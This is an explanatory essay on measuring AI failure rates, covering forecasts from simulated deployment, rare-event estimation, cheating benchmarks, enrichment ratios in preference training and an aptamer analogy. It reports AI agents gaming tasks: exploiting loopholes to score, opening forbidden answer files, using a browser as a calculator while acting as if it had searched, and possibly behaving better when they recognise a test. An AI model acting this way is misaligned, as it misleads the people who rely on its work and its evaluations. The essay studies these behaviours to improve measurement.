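In the first case, the half-and-half test is less precise than a random sample of the same size, because most real failures happen on ordinary prompts and the test has only half as many of those. Its estimate depends heavily on about five failures on ordinary prompts. If there had been eight by chance, the estimate would have been 0.18%. In the second case, the half-and-half test is as precise as a random sample of about 740,000 prompts.

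The large gain depends on knowing that ordinary prompts almost never fail, and this test is too small to show that. If none of n independent prompts fails, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. For 5,000 ordinary prompts, that limit is 0.06%, three times the overall failure rate in use. That evidence would have to come from a much larger sample, such as an earlier model's traffic.

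### Forecasts checked against real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of rate directly. The OpenAI researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers sampled the conversations uniformly, so ordinary and risky requests appeared in roughly their real proportions and the results needed no reweighting. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way.

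There are also results from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously caused failures. The table shows some of the figures for GPT-5.4, where a turn is one response by the model.

| Type of failure | On challenging prompts | Per 100,000 real turns | Forecast per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 11.5 |
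| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The harassment rate was about 330 times as high on challenging prompts as in real use. The factor was about 1,200 for violence and about 60 for sexual content, so no single factor would convert the rates on challenging prompts into real ones. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use but only the third most common on the challenging prompts. Two types of failure occurred in real conversations but never on the challenging prompts.

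Comparing models on the challenging prompts could also mislead. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on those prompts, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns in use. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where both methods were available. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

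The simulation did less well at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases, but that is a weak test when some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. The team finalised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected errors in the figures it used for comparison.

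The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test with the right mix of prompts can therefore still give inaccurate rates if the model's tools behave differently than they do in the real product.

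A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When the team showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If models behave better when they suspect a test, every fₖ in the formula is too low, and no choice of weights can correct this. But *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that voiced suspicion of a test cheated no less often than the others.

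Grading errors matter more as rates fall. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 2,000, it would add 50 cases per 100,000, which is nearly as high as the real harassment rate. The same error would barely affect a test rate of 21%. Graders also miss cases, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates in its tests as lower bounds.

### Failures too rare to count

A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the bias.

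Another approach, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), extrapolates from smaller tests. It starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most prompts, but the highest probability in a collection rises as the collection grows. The method measures how the probability rises from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%, then extends the trend to the top 0.001%, which a test of 1,000 prompts is too small to include.

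When the researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, but not one in a thousand from one in three thousand. The forecasts also depend on the test prompts, so an unrepresentative set can produce a misleading trend.

Methods for estimating still rarer events have their own faults. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that some estimators give estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. In their experiments on small models, the best method depended on whether an underestimate counted as worse than an overestimate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods typically cover only specific features of the output,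 vary the random draws for a single prompt, or need access to the model's internals.

A count of zero failures needs some adjustment before anyone can use it as a forecast, because a rate of zero would mean that failure is impossible. Williams and colleagues estimate the rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1) for K failures in N samples, so zero failures in 1,000 samples gives a rate of 0.05%. The true rate could still be much lower or several times higher.

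### What a cheating rate of 0.8% means

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, followed by two Anthropic models at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

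The range is good evidence that the models differ in how readily they cheat in these scenarios. But the scenarios were built to offer a chance to cheat, and much real work offers none, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is not the rate at which it cheats on the work people give it. If 5% of an agent's tasks offered a comparable chance, the overall rate would be 0.04% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.1% for the model at the other end of the table.

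Gray Swan argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a small rate leads to frequent dishonesty. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. If the 25 scenarios are weighted equally, 0.8% could mean a small risk in all of them, or a 20% risk in one and none in the others. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would need to know which of these was true.

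CheatBench suggests that this kind of unevenness is common. Phan and colleagues plant clues that lead to forbidden help. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata names a file containing the answer. The agent may notice the clue, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of runs on professional knowledge work and 2% of runs on board games. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no cheating by any agent on AIME 2025, but its automatic check flagged most runs on another task.

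Results from one benchmark transfer poorly to another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Grok 4.7 scored 78% on CheatBench and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 75%, the reverse of their order on Gray Swan's test. Small changes in a task's wording also affect how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply.

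A rate also counts every incident equally, however serious it is. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Near-duplicate tasks

If a benchmark contains several versions of nearly the same task, an average over tasks counts one ability or weakness several times. This could reverse a ranking in CheatBench. Over its ten categories, Claude Fable 5.1 has an average cheating rate of 45.6% and GPT-6 Astra has one of 47.4%, so Fable appears slightly more honest. In the drawing category, Fable cheated in 90% of runs and Astra in none. A second category of near-identical drawing tasks with the same results would raise Fable's average to 49.6% and lower Astra's to 43.1%, so Astra would appear more honest.

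Phan and colleagues limit this problem by calculating a rate for each category and then averaging the ten rates with equal weight, however many runs each category contains. Adding fifty more drawing tasks to the existing category would make its rate more precise without giving it more influence. This method follows the same principle as the clone weights for preference data and has the same weakness. Somebody has to decide which tasks belong together, and splitting the drawing category in two would double its influence again.

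Equal weights also don't match any real workload. GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3 have similar overall scores, 72% and 70%, but in software engineering Sol scored 0% and Kimi 53%. For a customer whose agents spend 90% of their time on software and the rest evenly on the other nine kinds of work, the weighted scores would be about 8% for Sol and 55% for Kimi. These figures are rough, partly because the software score counts a task as positive if the model cheated in any recorded attempt. They also assume that every task gives the model an opportunity to cheat. Phan and colleagues publish the rates by category, which at least lets users apply their own weights.

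### The enrichment ratio

Reweighting estimates how often something happens. To find out what a selection process favoured, an analyst can divide an output's share of the selected data by its share of the supply. This enrichment ratio was 0.83 for answer A and 2.5 for answer B in the opening example.

The ratio works because the supply cancels out. If an answer makes up a share s of the supply and reviewers keep a fraction k of its copies, its share of the selected data is sk / k̄, where k̄ is the fraction they keep overall. Dividing by s leaves

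enrichment ratio = k / k̄

In the example k̄ was 36%, so the reviewers' rates of 30% for A and 90% for B give the same 0.83 and 2.5.

The ratio for a common output cannot rise far above 1. Answer A started with 90% of the supply, so even if the reviewers had kept nothing else, its share could only have risen to 100%, for a ratio of 1.11. B's ratio could have reached 10. Dividing B's ratio by A's is therefore safer. The result here is 3, meaning the reviewers were three times as likely to keep a B as an A, and it would be the same for any supply that contained both.

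### The same ratio inside a trained model

Preference training also starts with a supply, the outputs of a reference model, and changes how often each one occurs. In the idealised case described earlier, the trained model's probability π\* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

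r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The fraction is the response's share of the output after training divided by its share before, so the first term is β times the logarithm of an enrichment ratio. Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation uses this first term as an implicit reward. It puts the term into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward model's score, then adjusts the model until the responses raters preferred tend to have higher values. If training changed a model's answers from 90% A and 10% B to 75% A and 25% B, the implicit rewards at β = 0.1 would be −0.018 for A and 0.092 for B. The gap of 0.11 is β times the logarithm of 3, the same factor as before.

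A response can have a high log-ratio and still be rare. If training raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its enrichment ratio is 1,000, but users will almost never see it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. It uses the average log-probability per token to measure how much fine-tuning increased a model's preference for a harmful response over a harmless one. This measure doesn't directly estimate how often the model writes harmful text, so the study also samples responses and has a judge score them.

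### Abundance and enrichment in the laboratory

Biochemists can check both kinds of count against a direct measurement of quality when they search for aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target molecule. They mix a vast collection of random strands with the target, wash away those that don't stick, copy the rest and repeat. Sequencing the collection after each round shows how many copies of each strand it contains. They can then make individual strands and measure the dissociation constant, the concentration of target at which half the strands are bound. A lower constant means tighter binding.

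In *Identifying high-affinity aptamer ligands with defined cross-reactivity*, Levay, Brenneman and colleagues (2015) did this for RNA strands selected to bind a human immune receptor. The table shows seven of the strands they tested. Enrichment here is the number of copies in round 5 divided by the number in round 4. Using each strand's share of the copies in a round, instead of its count, would multiply every ratio by the same factor, so the strands would rank the same.

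| Strand | Copies in round 5 | Enrichment | Dissociation constant (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 421,606 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 402 | 149,129 | 4.0 | 120 |
| 436 | 76,374 | 30.4 | 65 |
| 411 | 6,311 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 403 | 6,081 | 0.3 | over 500 |
| 454 | 3,147 | 4.2 | 8 |
| 446 | 409 | 4.6 | 10 |

Strand 446 bound more tightly than strand 401, which had about a thousand times as many copies. Seven strands had constants below 20, and they were spread evenly across high, medium and low copy numbers. When the researchers ranked the strands by enrichment rather than copy number, most of the tight binders were near the top. A second selection, against a different receptor, gave a similar result.

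Enrichment was still an imperfect guide. Strand 436 had by far the highest ratio but bound only moderately well, and the second selection had two similar exceptions. Four of the seven tight binders ranked high on both copy number and enrichment, so Levay and colleagues suggest using the two together. They sequenced most samples only once and could not calculate how reliable the comparison was.

In *High-throughput quantitative binding analysis of DNA aptamers using exonucleases* (2022), Canoura, Alkhamis and colleagues tested 28 DNA strands from selection experiments for binding to fentanyl and related drugs. They chose strands that were either very abundant after selection, or fairly abundant and at least twice as common as in an earlier round. All but two bound at useful strength, but the dissociation constants ranged from 4 nanomolar to micromolar values, which indicate binding hundreds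 of times weaker. They did not test strands that failed these abundance criteria, so the result doesn't show how much the criteria helped.

### Low counts, wrong baselines and later copying

The same laboratory work shows that an enrichment ratio can mislead when counts are low, because it is then very noisy. One variant of strand 411 went from 2 copies to 17, an enrichment of 8.5, but bound no more tightly than the original, whose enrichment was 1.6. If the copies were independent random draws, a 95% interval for the variant's ratio would run from about 2 to 37. Ranking thousands of items by enrichment will put many such accidents at the top. Adding half a copy to each count lowers this ratio to 7 and allows a ratio to be calculated for items that began with no copies. Requiring a minimum count or using an interval gives better protection against noise.

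A suitable baseline is also essential. Levay and colleagues attached their receptor to part of an antibody, so some strands could survive by binding to the antibody instead of the receptor. As a control, they exposed part of the collection to an ordinary antibody. One of the most common strands in the receptor pool was also enriched in the control pool. Without the control, it would have looked like a good candidate.

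Preference data has a similar problem, since typicality bias can make familiar wording more common among preferred responses, just as real quality can. The baseline matters too, because the ratio between a finished assistant and a model that has only been pretrained combines the effects of fine-tuning and raters' preferences. To isolate the preference stage, an analyst has to compare the assistant with the fine-tuned model from which that stage began.

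Finally, the ratio can't be used to distinguish selection from later copying. In the opening example, reposting A changed the ratios to 1.03 for A and 0.77 for B, reversing their order. The laboratory equivalent is PCR, the chemical reaction that copies the surviving strands. Levay and colleagues found that ordinary PCR copied strands with few G and C bases about three times as efficiently as emulsion PCR did, whether or not the strands bound well. Emulsion PCR copies more evenly because it first separates the strands into tiny droplets, so they don't compete. The equivalent for text is to count each selected example once, which requires a record of which copies came from the same example.
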